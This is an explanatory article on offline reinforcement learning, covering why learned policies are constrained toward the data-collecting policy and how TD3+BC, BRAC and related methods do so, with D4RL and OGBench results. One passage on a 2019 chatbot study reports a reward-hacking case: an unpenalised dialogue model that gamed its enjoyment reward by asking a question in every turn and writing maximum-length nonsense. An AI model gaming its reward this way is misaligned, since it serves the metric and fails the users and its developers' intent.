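# Density constraints in offline reinforcement learning and their cost on low-quality data

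## Why is a policy trained on fixed data kept close to the policy that collected it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ just below 1. In the usual online setting, the program gathers its own experience and adjusts as it goes. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns a policy from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment.

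Hospital records are one possible source of such data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the state is a patient's symptoms and test results, and the action is the test or treatment that the physician chose. The reward could be the patient's recovery. No clinic would let a half-trained policy learn from its mistakes on patients, but hospitals already hold long treatment histories.

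The behaviour policy, written π_β, is the distribution of actions in each state of the dataset, even when several policies collected the data. If one doctor always prescribes drug A for a condition, and a colleague with as many patients always prescribes drug B, the behaviour policy prescribes each drug half the time. Many offline methods keep the new policy close to π_β because the value estimates that guide training become unreliable for actions outside the data. But π_β includes the doctors' bad decisions as well as their good ones.

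### How training fails without a constraint

Many offline methods train two functions together. The critic, Q(s,a), estimates the future return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The actor is the policy itself, and training pushes it toward actions that the critic rates highly. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the critic's estimate Q(s,a) moves toward a number called the Bellman target:

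y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(·|s′).

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the dataset, but the actor chooses the next action a′, which the policy that collected the data may never have taken in s′.

Suppose a hospital's records cover doses of a drug between one and three units, and patients did better on three than on one. Early in training, the actor puts some probability on ten units. This is an out-of-distribution action, one that the behaviour policy never or almost never takes in the given state. The critic has no data near ten units, so its estimate there depends on how the neural network extrapolates the trend, and may well be too high. The target for the preceding recorded decision uses this estimate, so an overestimate also raises the estimated value of an ordinary treatment. The actor then shifts toward ten units because the critic's estimate is higher there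 than for any dose the doctors tried, and later targets use that estimate more often. An online learner would try the dose, observe the bad result and lower the estimate, but an offline learner cannot collect that observation.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying problem extrapolation error, which is error in the critic's estimates for actions that the dataset does not cover. They point out that these errors need not be positive on average. But an actor that searches for the highest estimate will favor actions the critic overestimates, so random noise in the critic becomes systematic overestimation.

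How the error spreads can be written down. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, let ζ_k(s,a) stand for the gap between the critic's estimate after k rounds of Q-learning and the true optimal value, and δ_k(s,a) for the error that round k itself introduces in fitting its target. Then

ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ max_a′ E[ζ_{k−1}(s′,a′)].

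With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 at the next state can add 9.9 to the error at the current state. The maximum is taken over all actions, including those for which training never reduces δ because they don't appear in the dataset.

Experiments support this explanation. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm built for online use, on three fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One dataset came from a million steps with heavy random noise, for wide coverage, and another came from an expert. The third was the stream of transitions that an online agent was learning from, which the offline agent trained on at the same time. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data. The shared stream is the most informative comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and only the online agent's choices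 had shaped that data. The offline agent still did worse in every trial. On the expert data, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not take, and its value estimates diverged.

Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing with another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policies earned negative returns, while the critic's Q-values grew so large that Kumar and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale. The discrepancy remained when they used larger datasets. More data should reduce ordinary overfitting, so the cause is probably something else. The explanation above predicts this result, because more expert data adds records of the same good actions but none of the actions that the critic overrates. Levine and colleagues, describing the same experiment, write that the return first improves and then falls sharply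 during training, which they call "unlearning".

The failure occurs with discrete actions as well as with the continuous joint movements of robots. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, where the agent chooses among a handful of joystick actions, using data from a single behaviour policy. These algorithms scored below that policy.

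Kumar and colleagues found that an unconstrained algorithm often did well on data from a random policy. They explain that such a policy gives every action equal probability, so no action is out of distribution. This is consistent with out-of-distribution actions causing the failures on other data, although a random policy is also easy to outperform.

### Closeness, and what it costs

One way to avoid errors caused by actions outside the data is to keep the policy from choosing them. Behaviour cloning takes this approach all the way, ignoring rewards and training the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the dataset's actions. It uses no critic, so extrapolation error cannot arise. But the cloned policy can be expected to do only about as well as the policy it copies, and Fujimoto and Gu (2021) note in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* that its success depends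 heavily on how good the data-collecting process was.

A density constraint limits or penalises the divergence between the learned policy's action probabilities and the behaviour policy's, as a compromise between cloning and free optimisation. Some papers call it a "distributional constraint". Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as D(π, π_β) ≤ ε, where D measures how far apart two distributions are and ε is the maximum distance allowed. They place TD3+BC, BRAC and CQL in this class. TD3+BC adds a cloning term to the actor's objective, BRAC penalises a divergence directly, and CQL gets a similar effect by altering the critic's values.

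The constraint applies to actions rather than states because, as Levine and colleagues explain, training evaluates the critic only at states from the dataset, so only the action can be unfamiliar. States become a problem once the trained policy runs, because its actions lead to states that are rare in the data. In theory, keeping the policy close to the one that collected the data limits this problem too. If the divergence between the two policies' actions is at most ε, the divergence between the states they visit is at most of order ε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 10,000, so the guarantee is very loose, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge.

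A divergence compares action probabilities and has no term for reward, so constraining a policy with one penalises it for moving away from bad actions in the data as well as good ones. Levine and colleagues warned in 2020 that the behaviour policy, and every policy close to it, may be much worse than the best policy the data could support. Kumar and colleagues had already called this kind of constraint "overly restrictive". In their example, the behaviour policy is nearly uniform over actions, so a learned policy that must resemble it will also act almost at random, even if the data is sufficient to learn a strong policy. They preferred to restrict only which actions the policy may take, not their probabilities. Unconstrained training fails badly enough that some restriction is hard to avoid, but how much performance is lost by staying close to the behaviour policy's probabilities depends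 on the data.

### The D4RL datasets and their score

Much of the evidence on that question comes from D4RL, a set of simulated tasks and fixed datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released so that researchers could compare offline methods on the same data. Its locomotion tasks use HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker. For each robot, the datasets differ in the policy behind them:

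- **Random**: a million steps from a randomly initialised policy.
- **Medium**: a million steps from one policy whose online training the authors stopped early.
- **Medium-replay**: everything the learner experienced on its way to the medium level, so a mixture of many policies from the worst upward. These sets are smaller, between about 100,000 and 200,000 steps in the original release.
- **Medium-expert**: two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker source such as a partly trained policy.
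- **Expert**: demonstrations from an expert policy alone.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the simplest dataset, the robot walks from a fixed start to a specific goal. The "diverse" datasets send it from random starts to random goals, and the "play" datasets send it between hand-picked places, which may not include the goal used in the test. A policy may therefore have to join the start of one recorded walk to the end of another, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. Behaviour cloning scored 65 in the smallest maze and 0 in all the medium and large ones.

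Those figures are normalised scores:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A score of 0 is the return of uniformly random actions and 100 that of an expert, which for the locomotion tasks is an agent that SAC trained online. In AntMaze the upper reference is an estimate of the best possible score. Results can fall below 0 or exceed 100. On HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues report the following for behaviour cloning and for SAC without any constraint, when both learn only from the fixed data:

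| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | Unconstrained SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 36.1 | −4.3 |
| Medium-replay | 38.4 | −2.4 |
| Medium-expert | 35.8 | 1.8 |

The pattern holds across the other two robots. Unconstrained SAC beats cloning on all three random datasets and loses to it on the other nine, which agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found on their own data. But its advantage on random data is small outside HalfCheetah. SAC scores 11.3 to cloning's 8.6 on Hopper, and 4.1 to 1.6 on Walker2d.

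Scores from different sources may not be comparable. Fujimoto and Gu's own implementation of cloning scored 67.6 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, nearly twice the figure in the table. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) write in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark but relies on simulator software that is no longer maintained. They have regenerated many of its tasks on current versions. Their library also offers a separate set of locomotion data that uses the same score formula but stronger experts. These experts' returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 represents a better policy there than on D4RL.

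### Three meanings of "low quality"

Papers that discuss poor data can mean any of three things, and a density constraint matters differently in each.

Low average return describes the behaviour policy as a whole, and D4RL's random datasets have it by construction. Some of the recorded actions may still be good, and a policy with a very low average may even have tried everything worth trying.

A density constraint is hardest to justify when good actions are present in the data but rare. It is possible to learn from the data that a better action exists and roughly what its value is, yet the constraint still pulls the policy back to the common, worse ones. Medium-replay data plausibly contain many such states, since they mix later, better behaviour with the failures of early training. Good actions can also be rare only locally, as when a dataset is respectable on average but has a few states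 in which nearly every recorded action was a mistake.

Levine and colleagues observe that if a dataset never shows the high-reward parts of the environment, a learner may have no way to discover them. Loosening the constraint helps little, because it leads the actor to actions whose values the critic can't estimate reliably. For example, a random policy for HalfCheetah may try all sorts of joint movements near its starting posture but never reach a fast run, so the data lacks the actions that matter at full speed. A low score on random data is therefore weak evidence against density constraints until one knows whether missing actions caused it.

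A simple example of the rare-action case has one state and two actions, either of which ends the episode. The behaviour policy takes the bad action, which has value 0, with probability 0.95, and the good action, which has value 1, with probability 0.05. In the hospital, this would mean that doctors chose a treatment that never works 95 times in 100 and one that always works the other 5 times.

The good action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, so a policy that takes the good action with probability p earns p on average. The behaviour policy takes it 5 percent of the time, so both that policy and an exact clone earn 0.05. A policy that always takes the good action earns 1. A thousand records would include about fifty of the good action, so the critic can learn its value from the data without extrapolating. To get from 0.05 to 1, a policy must make the good action twenty times as likely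 as it is in the data and stop taking the action that makes up 95 percent of the records.

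## How does the behaviour-cloning term in TD3+BC work?

Of the three density-constrained methods, TD3+BC is the simplest. Fujimoto and Gu made it from TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm descended from DDPG, by adding one term to the actor's objective and rescaling the states. TD3's actor is deterministic, which means that it outputs a single action π(s) for each state instead of a distribution. Online, TD3 trains the actor to maximise Q(s,π(s)), the critic's estimate for that action. TD3+BC maximises the following, averaged over the recorded pairs (s,a):

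λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term is TD3's own objective. The second subtracts the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and on its own it would be plain behaviour cloning. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The critic's own training has no such penalty. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SelfBC*, write out its target as

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)), with a′ = π(s′) + noise.

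The minimum over two critics and the small random noise both come from online TD3, where they reduce overestimation. The cloning term affects this target only through a′, by keeping the actor near the recorded actions. The critic then estimates the return of the constrained policy, with no penalty for the policy's distance from the data.

### Why the scale of Q matters

If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared distance is at most 4 in each dimension, whatever the task. Q has no fixed range. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value and leaves the best policy unchanged, but with a fixed λ it would also double the weight of value against cloning. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

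λ = α / mean|Q(s,a)|, with α = 2.5.

TD3+BC computes the mean of |Q| on each small batch of training data and treats λ as a constant when differentiating the objective. A larger α weakens the constraint because it multiplies the value term. The documentation in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.td3_bc* describes alpha as the weight of the cloning loss, but the code multiplies Q by alpha. The code also takes the mean of |Q| at the policy's actions rather than the recorded ones, and averages the squared error over the action's dimensions.

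The normalisation reduces the need to change the search range for the closeness weight when returns are larger. Park, Li and Levine (2025) left it out of a related method in *Flow Q-Learning*, and searched weights from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks but from 1,000 to 30,000 on a group of robotic-hand tasks with much larger returns. They recommend turning it on for new tasks.

Some dependence on scale remains after dividing by mean|Q|, because the mean reflects the total return, whereas the actor's choice depends on the difference in value between actions in one state. For example, if the agent earns about 1 per step in a long task and γ = 0.99, Q is about 100 and λ is 0.025. An action that would add 1 to the return then adds only 0.025 to the objective, which is about the same size as the penalty for moving 0.16 away from a recorded action.

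TD3+BC's other change is to normalise the states. It subtracts each feature's mean over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation, so that joint angles and velocities are on similar scales. This is common practice in deep reinforcement learning, but Fujimoto and Gu found it harmful on AntMaze and left it out there.

### The pull toward the mean action

Many recorded actions may belong to the same state, or to states so similar that the network treats them alike. Let ā be their mean. For a deterministic policy, the average penalty in that state splits into two parts:

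E[(π(s) − a)²] = (π(s) − ā)² + Var(a).

Liu and colleagues prove this for a more general weighted form. The variance does not depend on the policy, so training cannot reduce it. The cloning term's effect on the policy therefore depends on the data only through ā, and is the same whether every recorded action equals ā or none does.

Now suppose that Q is roughly a straight line near ā, with slope ∂Q/∂a. The objective is highest where its derivative, λ·∂Q/∂a − 2(π(s) − ā), equals zero. This gives

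π(s) = ā + (λ/2)·∂Q/∂a.

The policy starts from the average of what the data contain and moves uphill by an amount proportional to the slope.

In the rare-action example, suppose the bad action is −0.5 and the good one is +0.5. If 95 percent of the records contain the bad action and 5 percent the good one, cloning alone would choose the mean, 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45. To reach +0.5, the policy must move 0.95, which requires λ·∂Q/∂a = 1.9. At α = 2.5, Q must therefore rise by 76 percent of mean|Q| between the two actions. If it rises by 20 percent of mean|Q|, the policy stops at −0.20, between the two clusters.

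How demanding this is depends on the task. With the example's values of 0 and 1, mean|Q| over the data is only 0.05, so the slope of Q is twenty times the mean and the actor moves past +0.5 to the edge of its range. In the long task, where Q is near 100, the same difference of 1 moves the actor by 0.0125, to −0.4375. The actor can behave this differently even if the critic is right about both actions in both tasks.

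A similar shortfall appears when Q is curved. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the recorded action differs from the best one and λ is finite, the policy that optimises TD3+BC's objective is strictly worse than the best policy. Its test case is a single decision with a two-dimensional action a. The action's value is −‖a‖², so the best choice is (0,0), but the data cluster around (2,2). For a fixed λ, the optimum under squared error is (2,2)/(1+λ), which approaches the best action only as λ grows without limit. In the experiment, TD3+BC settled on a compromise between the data and the best action with each of three cloning losses.

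The theorem does not quantify the loss, which may be tiny when λ·∂Q/∂a is large. Its condition also has to be applied carefully when a state has several recorded actions, because the behaviour-cloning term pulls the policy only toward their mean. If the actions are scattered evenly around the best one, they may all be suboptimal without biasing the policy.

The mean can also be an action that nobody took, so the behaviour-cloning term can pull the policy towards the out-of-distribution actions it is meant to prevent. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. If half steer to −0.5 and half to +0.5, the mean is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) illustrates the same outcome for a cloner trained on squared error. The critic may push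 the actor to one side, but the data contain no action at 0, so the critic's estimate there comes from interpolation.

### Why the term counts as forward KL

Papers often class this squared distance as a KL divergence. The connection is to imagine that the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution centred on π(s) with a fixed variance σ². For a one-dimensional action, the negative log-probability of a recorded action is then

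−log π(a|s) = (π(s) − a)² / (2σ²) + constant.

Forward KL, KL(π_β‖π), is the average of log π_β(a|s) − log π(a|s) over the data's actions. Only log π(a|s) depends on the learned policy, so the π(s) that minimises the squared error also minimises forward KL. *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) gives this argument for behaviour cloning in general. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) writes TD3+BC's objective with log π(a|s) and identifies the term as forward KL.

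TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, so the Gaussian is only a way of interpreting the loss. A policy that puts all its probability on one action has an infinite forward KL if the data contain any other action. Squared error and forward KL also stop being equivalent once a policy learns its own variance. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) compared cloning losses on expert data, with no reward signal. Squared error with a deterministic policy worked significantly better than the forward-KL loss of a method called CDC, which trains a stochastic policy.

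Forward KL produces the averaging only when the policy cannot put a separate peak on each cluster. It heavily penalises a policy for giving little probability to an action common in the data, so the policy has to cover both clusters. A distribution with two peaks could put one on each, but a single Gaussian of fixed width has to sit between them. Cetin and colleagues observed this with AWAC, a related method that clones recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value. They pooled data from agents trained on different tasks and found that the fitted Gaussian's mean lay far from the mean of the distribution it was meant to match. Larger networks recovered much of the performance lost on such pooled data, so averaging was probably not the main cause of the loss.

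### The original evaluation

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL's fifteen locomotion datasets, with five random seeds each. They trained for a million steps and averaged the last ten evaluations of ten episodes. The normalised scores summed to these totals:

| Method | Total over 15 datasets | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 979.3 | 33.4 |
| Fisher-BRC | 974.6 | 108.3 |
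| CQL (rerun) | 764.3 | 61.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 595.3 | 91.5 |

Fisher-BRC, published the same year, trains a generative model of the data and builds its critic around that model. Its score differs from TD3+BC's by 4.7 points in total, or about 0.3 per dataset, so the two methods tied, but TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes while Fisher-BRC took more than two hours. The CQL figure comes from the CQL authors' code, which scores lower than the CQL paper reports, so the gap to CQL may be partly due to implementation.

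Of TD3+BC's 384-point advantage over cloning, 144 points come from the medium datasets, 142 from medium-expert, 51 from expert, 37 from medium-replay and 10 from random. The small gain on medium-replay is what one would expect if the pull toward the mean does most harm on mixed data, but the scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. On D4RL's revised datasets, TD3+BC's three medium-replay scores sum to 187 instead of 100, while its score on Hopper medium falls from 99.5 to 59.3. The overall total hardly changes, at 1013.2.

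Ablations showed that TD3+BC needs both its Q-value term and its behaviour-cloning term. Without the cloning term, TD3 performed poorly except on some of the random datasets. The full method never did worse than cloning alone, even on expert data. Removing state normalisation had the smallest effect.

Fujimoto and Gu also varied α from 1 to 4. Scores were effectively the same at 2 and 3, but began to fall on some tasks at 1, which gives imitation more weight, and at 4, which gives value more weight. With everything else fixed, the policy's distance from the mean action is proportional to α, so it changes fourfold over this range. In the rare-action example, the rise in value needed to reach +0.5 falls from 190 percent of mean|Q| at α = 1 to about 48 percent at α = 4. They had chosen α = 2.5 using one separate seed on two datasets, Hopper medium and Hopper expert, neither of which is mixed.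 For other tasks, they suggest raising λ if the policy performs much like the behaviour policy and lowering it if the value estimates diverge. The first check requires estimating the policy's performance, which is hard without running it. Later work has changed the weight in several ways, and TD3+BC's successor ReBRAC retunes it.

The method is still in use with its original normalisation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (Su, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a modified version to turn three scaled turbines in a wind tunnel, using data logged under several controllers. It added a third term because the unmodified method made the turbines' commands fluctuate rapidly. The policy produced about 10 percent more power than pointing each turbine straight into the wind, and did slightly better than the best controller in its data. The small margin could reflect the pull toward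 the data or how good that controller already was.

### Replacing the mean with a model of the data

In Flow Q-learning, Park and colleagues address the averaging problem by measuring the squared distance from a flow model's action instead of the recorded action. They first train the flow model to imitate the data, without any value term. The model takes a state and a random noise vector z, and moves z in ten steps to an action μ_θ(s,z). Each training example combines a recorded action a, a noise vector x⁰ and a time t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction a − x⁰ at the intermediate point (1−t)x⁰ + ta. After training, different noise vectors lead to different actions, so the model can reproduce two clusters of actions with a gap between them.

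A second network, μ_ω(s,z), maps the same noise to an action in one step. It is the policy that eventually runs, and it minimises

−Q(s, μ_ω(s,z)) + α‖μ_ω(s,z) − μ_θ(s,z)‖².

Here α multiplies the distance, so a larger α strengthens the constraint. Using a separate network avoids differentiating Q through all ten steps of the flow, which is slow and often unstable.

The earlier derivation applies to each noise vector z separately, with 1/α in place of λ. The policy's action is the flow model's action for z plus a step in the direction that increases Q. Near the obstacle, the flow model maps half the noise vectors to the left route and half to the right, so no step starts from the middle.

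The same change helps little when the good action is rare. In the 95-to-5 example, 95 percent of the noise vectors start at −0.5 and must move 1.0 to reach +0.5. This requires λ·∂Q/∂a = 2.0, slightly more than the 1.9 that TD3+BC needs. If Q were linear across the whole range and neither policy reached the edge of it, the two policies would have the same average action and therefore the same expected value. The flow model helps when value dips between the clusters, as it does at the obstacle.

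Park and colleagues show that their distance term is an upper bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a deterministic policy, TD3+BC's squared error is exactly the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the policy's single action and the data, although Park and colleagues list TD3+BC under KL and contrast it with their method. The methods differ in that only Park and colleagues' policy can represent several clusters of actions.

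They tested Flow Q-learning on 73 tasks, most of them from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark than D4RL. The closest comparison with a single-peaked policy is ReBRAC. Another is FBRAC, which uses the same flow model but does differentiate Q through its steps. These are average success rates, in percent, over five tasks in each group:

| OGBench task group | ReBRAC | FBRAC | Flow Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
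| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 0 | 16 | 60 |
| Arm moving two cubes | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Arm with drawer, window and buttons | 41 | 45 | 56 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 21 | 14 | 30 |
| Large maze | 81 | 60 | 79 |
| Giant maze | 26 | 4 | 9 |

Flow Q-learning performs best on the arm tasks, where Park and colleagues describe the data as highly multimodal, but has no advantage in these two mazes. FBRAC's results suggest that a more expressive policy also needs a good training method. Cetin and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they replaced the Gaussian with more expressive distributions. Users of Flow Q-learning must also choose the constraint strength α, which Park and colleagues report needs tuning for each environment, according to how suboptimal the dataset is.

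## How does a reverse-KL penalty work, and how does BRAC apply it?

TD3+BC measures how far apart two actions are. BRAC, short for behaviour regularised actor critic, instead compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same action. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built it as a framework with interchangeable parts, so that they could test which details of earlier offline methods mattered. It accepts several divergences, of which reverse KL has the simplest theory:

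KL(π‖π_β) = E[log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s)], with a drawn from π(·|s).

Reverse KL is an average over the learned policy's actions. An action that the policy takes much more often than it appears in the data adds a large positive term, and the divergence is infinite if the policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes. But an action that the policy stops taking drops out of the average, however common it is in the data, so the policy can abandon most of the recorded behaviour while the divergence stays finite. In the rare-action example, always taking the good action gives a reverse KL of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, while the forward KL is infinite.

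### The best policy under the penalty

In a single state, the actor maximises

E[Q(s,a)] − α·KL(π‖π_β), with a drawn from π(·|s).

A larger α means a stronger constraint. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

Q(s,a) − α[log(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)) + 1] − μ = 0.

Only Q and the ratio of probabilities vary from action to action. Solving for π(a|s), and collecting the constants into a factor Z(s) that makes the probabilities sum to 1, gives

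π(a|s) = π_β(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s).

The objective is concave in π, so this is its maximum. Under the best policy, each action's probability is its probability in the data times a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. A very large α keeps this policy close to the behaviour policy, while a very small α puts nearly all the probability on the highest-value action that the behaviour policy ever takes.

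In the rare-action example, where the two actions are worth 1 and 0, the good action's probability is 0.05e / (0.05e + 0.95) = 0.125 at α = 1. It rises to 0.887 at α = 0.2 and to 0.999 at α = 0.1.

More generally, let p be the good action's share of the data and Δ its advantage in value. Dividing one action's probability by the other's gives odds of

[p/(1−p)]·exp(Δ/α).

The good action becomes the more likely one only when Δ/α exceeds ln((1−p)/p). For p = 0.05 this threshold is 2.94, so α must be below 0.34. The threshold rises to 5.29 for p = 0.005 and 7.60 for p = 0.0005. Because it grows only logarithmically as the action gets rarer, reducing α by a factor of 2.6 offsets a hundredfold drop in frequency. The critic may be a tighter limit than the penalty, since a thousand records of that state would probably contain no example of an action with p = 0.0005.

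If the behaviour policy is uniformly random, the same formula determines how random the learned policy must remain. With 100 equally common actions, one of which has a value 1 higher than the rest, the best action gets a probability of 0.03 at α = 1, 0.60 at α = 0.2 and 0.996 at α = 0.1.

For continuous actions, suppose that the data in some state follow a Gaussian distribution with mean ā and variance σ², and that Q is roughly a straight line. Multiplying the Gaussian by exp(Q/α) gives another Gaussian with the same variance and the mean

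ā + (σ²/α)·∂Q/∂a.

TD3+BC's policy also moves from ā in the direction that increases Q, but by (λ/2)·∂Q/∂a, which does not include the variance. Under reverse KL, doubling the standard deviation of the recorded actions lets the policy move four times as far, and in states where the behaviour policy was almost deterministic, the learned policy hardly moves.

Unlike TD3+BC, BRAC does not divide Q by mean|Q|. Only the ratio Q/α matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten.

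### In the critic's target or in the actor alone

Wu and colleagues compare two places for the penalty. Both use the actor's objective above, averaged over the states in the dataset. In the version they call value penalty, the critic's target contains the penalty as well:

y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α·KL(π(·|s′)‖π_β(·|s′))], with a′ drawn from π(·|s′).

The other version, policy regularisation, uses the ordinary critic target r + γQ(s′,a′) and adds the penalty only to the actor's objective. TD3+BC has this structure.

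When the critic's target includes the penalty, the critic estimates the sum of future rewards minus all future penalties. This lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to states with large penalties. As Levine and colleagues explain, the policy learns to avoid actions that would later require it to diverge from the data, as well as divergence in the present state.

For example, suppose doctors choose equally often between treatments A and B, which give the same immediate reward. After A, every doctor gives the same routine care, which is worth 0.5. After B, the patient is in the rare-action state. In that state, with α = 0.2, the policy takes the good action with probability 0.887. Its reverse KL is 2.31, so the penalty is 0.46.

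Under policy regularisation, the critic's estimate is 0.887 for the state after B and 0.5 for the state after A, so the actor moves toward B. The value penalty lowers the estimate for the state after B to 0.887 − 0.46, or about 0.43, so the actor moves toward A. This makes the policy worse if the critic's estimate for the rare action is accurate, but prevents a mistake if the critic has overestimated that action from a handful of records.

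*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) had put a KL penalty inside the value function of a chatbot earlier the same year. The researchers treated each next word as an action from a vocabulary of 20,000 and rewarded signs of enjoyment in the user's replies, such as positive sentiment and laughter. Their fixed dataset held 14,232 pairs of user input and chatbot response. They measured divergence from a language model pretrained on movie dialogue and Reddit conversations, which is a stronger reference than a model fitted to so little data.

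Ninety crowdworkers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The three KL-penalised versions had total scores between 14.0 and 14.7, compared with 11.1 and 11.9 for two versions of Q-learning without the penalty. One unpenalised model had learned to collect reward by asking a question in every turn and always writing replies of the maximum length, even though much of the text was nonsense. Compared with the original language model, reinforcement learning drew more positive reactions from users but did not improve the quality ratings.

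Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021) describe a weakness in each placement in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*. With policy regularisation, extrapolation error in the critic can grow large enough to outweigh the actor's penalty. They argue that the value penalty distorts the critic's estimates even when rewards alone would lead the policy to match the data. The second objection seems weaker, because a policy that matches the data closely has a KL near zero.

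Fisher-BRC, which tied with TD3+BC on D4RL, defines the critic as log π_β(a|s) plus a learned offset and penalises the offset's slope with respect to the action. The critic's value then falls for actions that are unlikely under the behaviour model.

### Estimating the behaviour policy's density

To compute the reverse KL, BRAC needs log π_β(a|s) for actions that the learned policy chooses, many of which are not in the dataset. The dataset contains actions but not their probabilities. TD3+BC doesn't need these probabilities because its cloning term uses only the recorded actions.

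BRAC's main solution is to first fit a stochastic policy to the data by maximising the average log-probability of the recorded actions. It then uses this cloned policy in place of π_β. During training, BRAC draws an action from π and estimates the divergence as the action's log-probability under π minus its log-probability under the clone.

The alternative is a dual form, which needs no density for the behaviour policy. Rewritten with a positive function h, the version that Wu and colleagues use is

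KL(π‖π_β) = max over h of {1 + E[log h(a)] − E_β[h(a)]}.

The first average is over the learned policy's actions and the second is over the data's. The best h is the ratio π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), and substituting it gives back the reverse KL. A neural network learns h from samples alone. But the network is trained to maximise this expression while the actor is trained to make the resulting penalty small. Wu and colleagues found that the dual form was more sensitive to hyperparameters, possibly for this reason.

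Levine and colleagues warn that a cloned policy that fits a single Gaussian to data with several clusters may fail to keep the learned policy away from out-of-distribution actions, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that constraint methods "can fail dramatically" in this case. In the obstacle example, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its density at 0 is 1.65 times its density at either of the actions that drivers took. The penalty therefore encourages steering straight ahead, which it would forbid if the density were accurate.

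The clone's variance can also be too small. If both policies are Gaussian, with means μ_π and μ_0 and standard deviations σ_π and σ_0, then

KL = log(σ_0/σ_π) + [σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_0)²]/(2σ_0²) − 1/2.

If the means differ by 0.1, the term for that difference is 0.5 when σ_0 is 0.1 but 50 when σ_0 is 0.01. Its gradient also grows as 1/σ_0², so even a small difference in means can outweigh the value term when the clone is overconfident.

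In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks fitted by maximum likelihood predicted very small variances in states far from the demonstrations, where they should have been least certain. To isolate the effect, they fixed the cloned policy's mean to that of a policy with 60 percent of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and returns either grew more slowly or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

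Using a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, solved the problem, while setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, policies trained with the Gaussian process succeeded almost every time. Policies trained with the same mean but with variances from neural networks never succeeded more than about 20 percent of the time.

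These agents gathered new experience online, so they entered states that the demonstrations did not cover. BRAC trains only at states in the dataset, where the clone should be more reliable. The clone's variance can still be very small there if the behaviour policy was nearly deterministic.

### What Wu and colleagues tested and found

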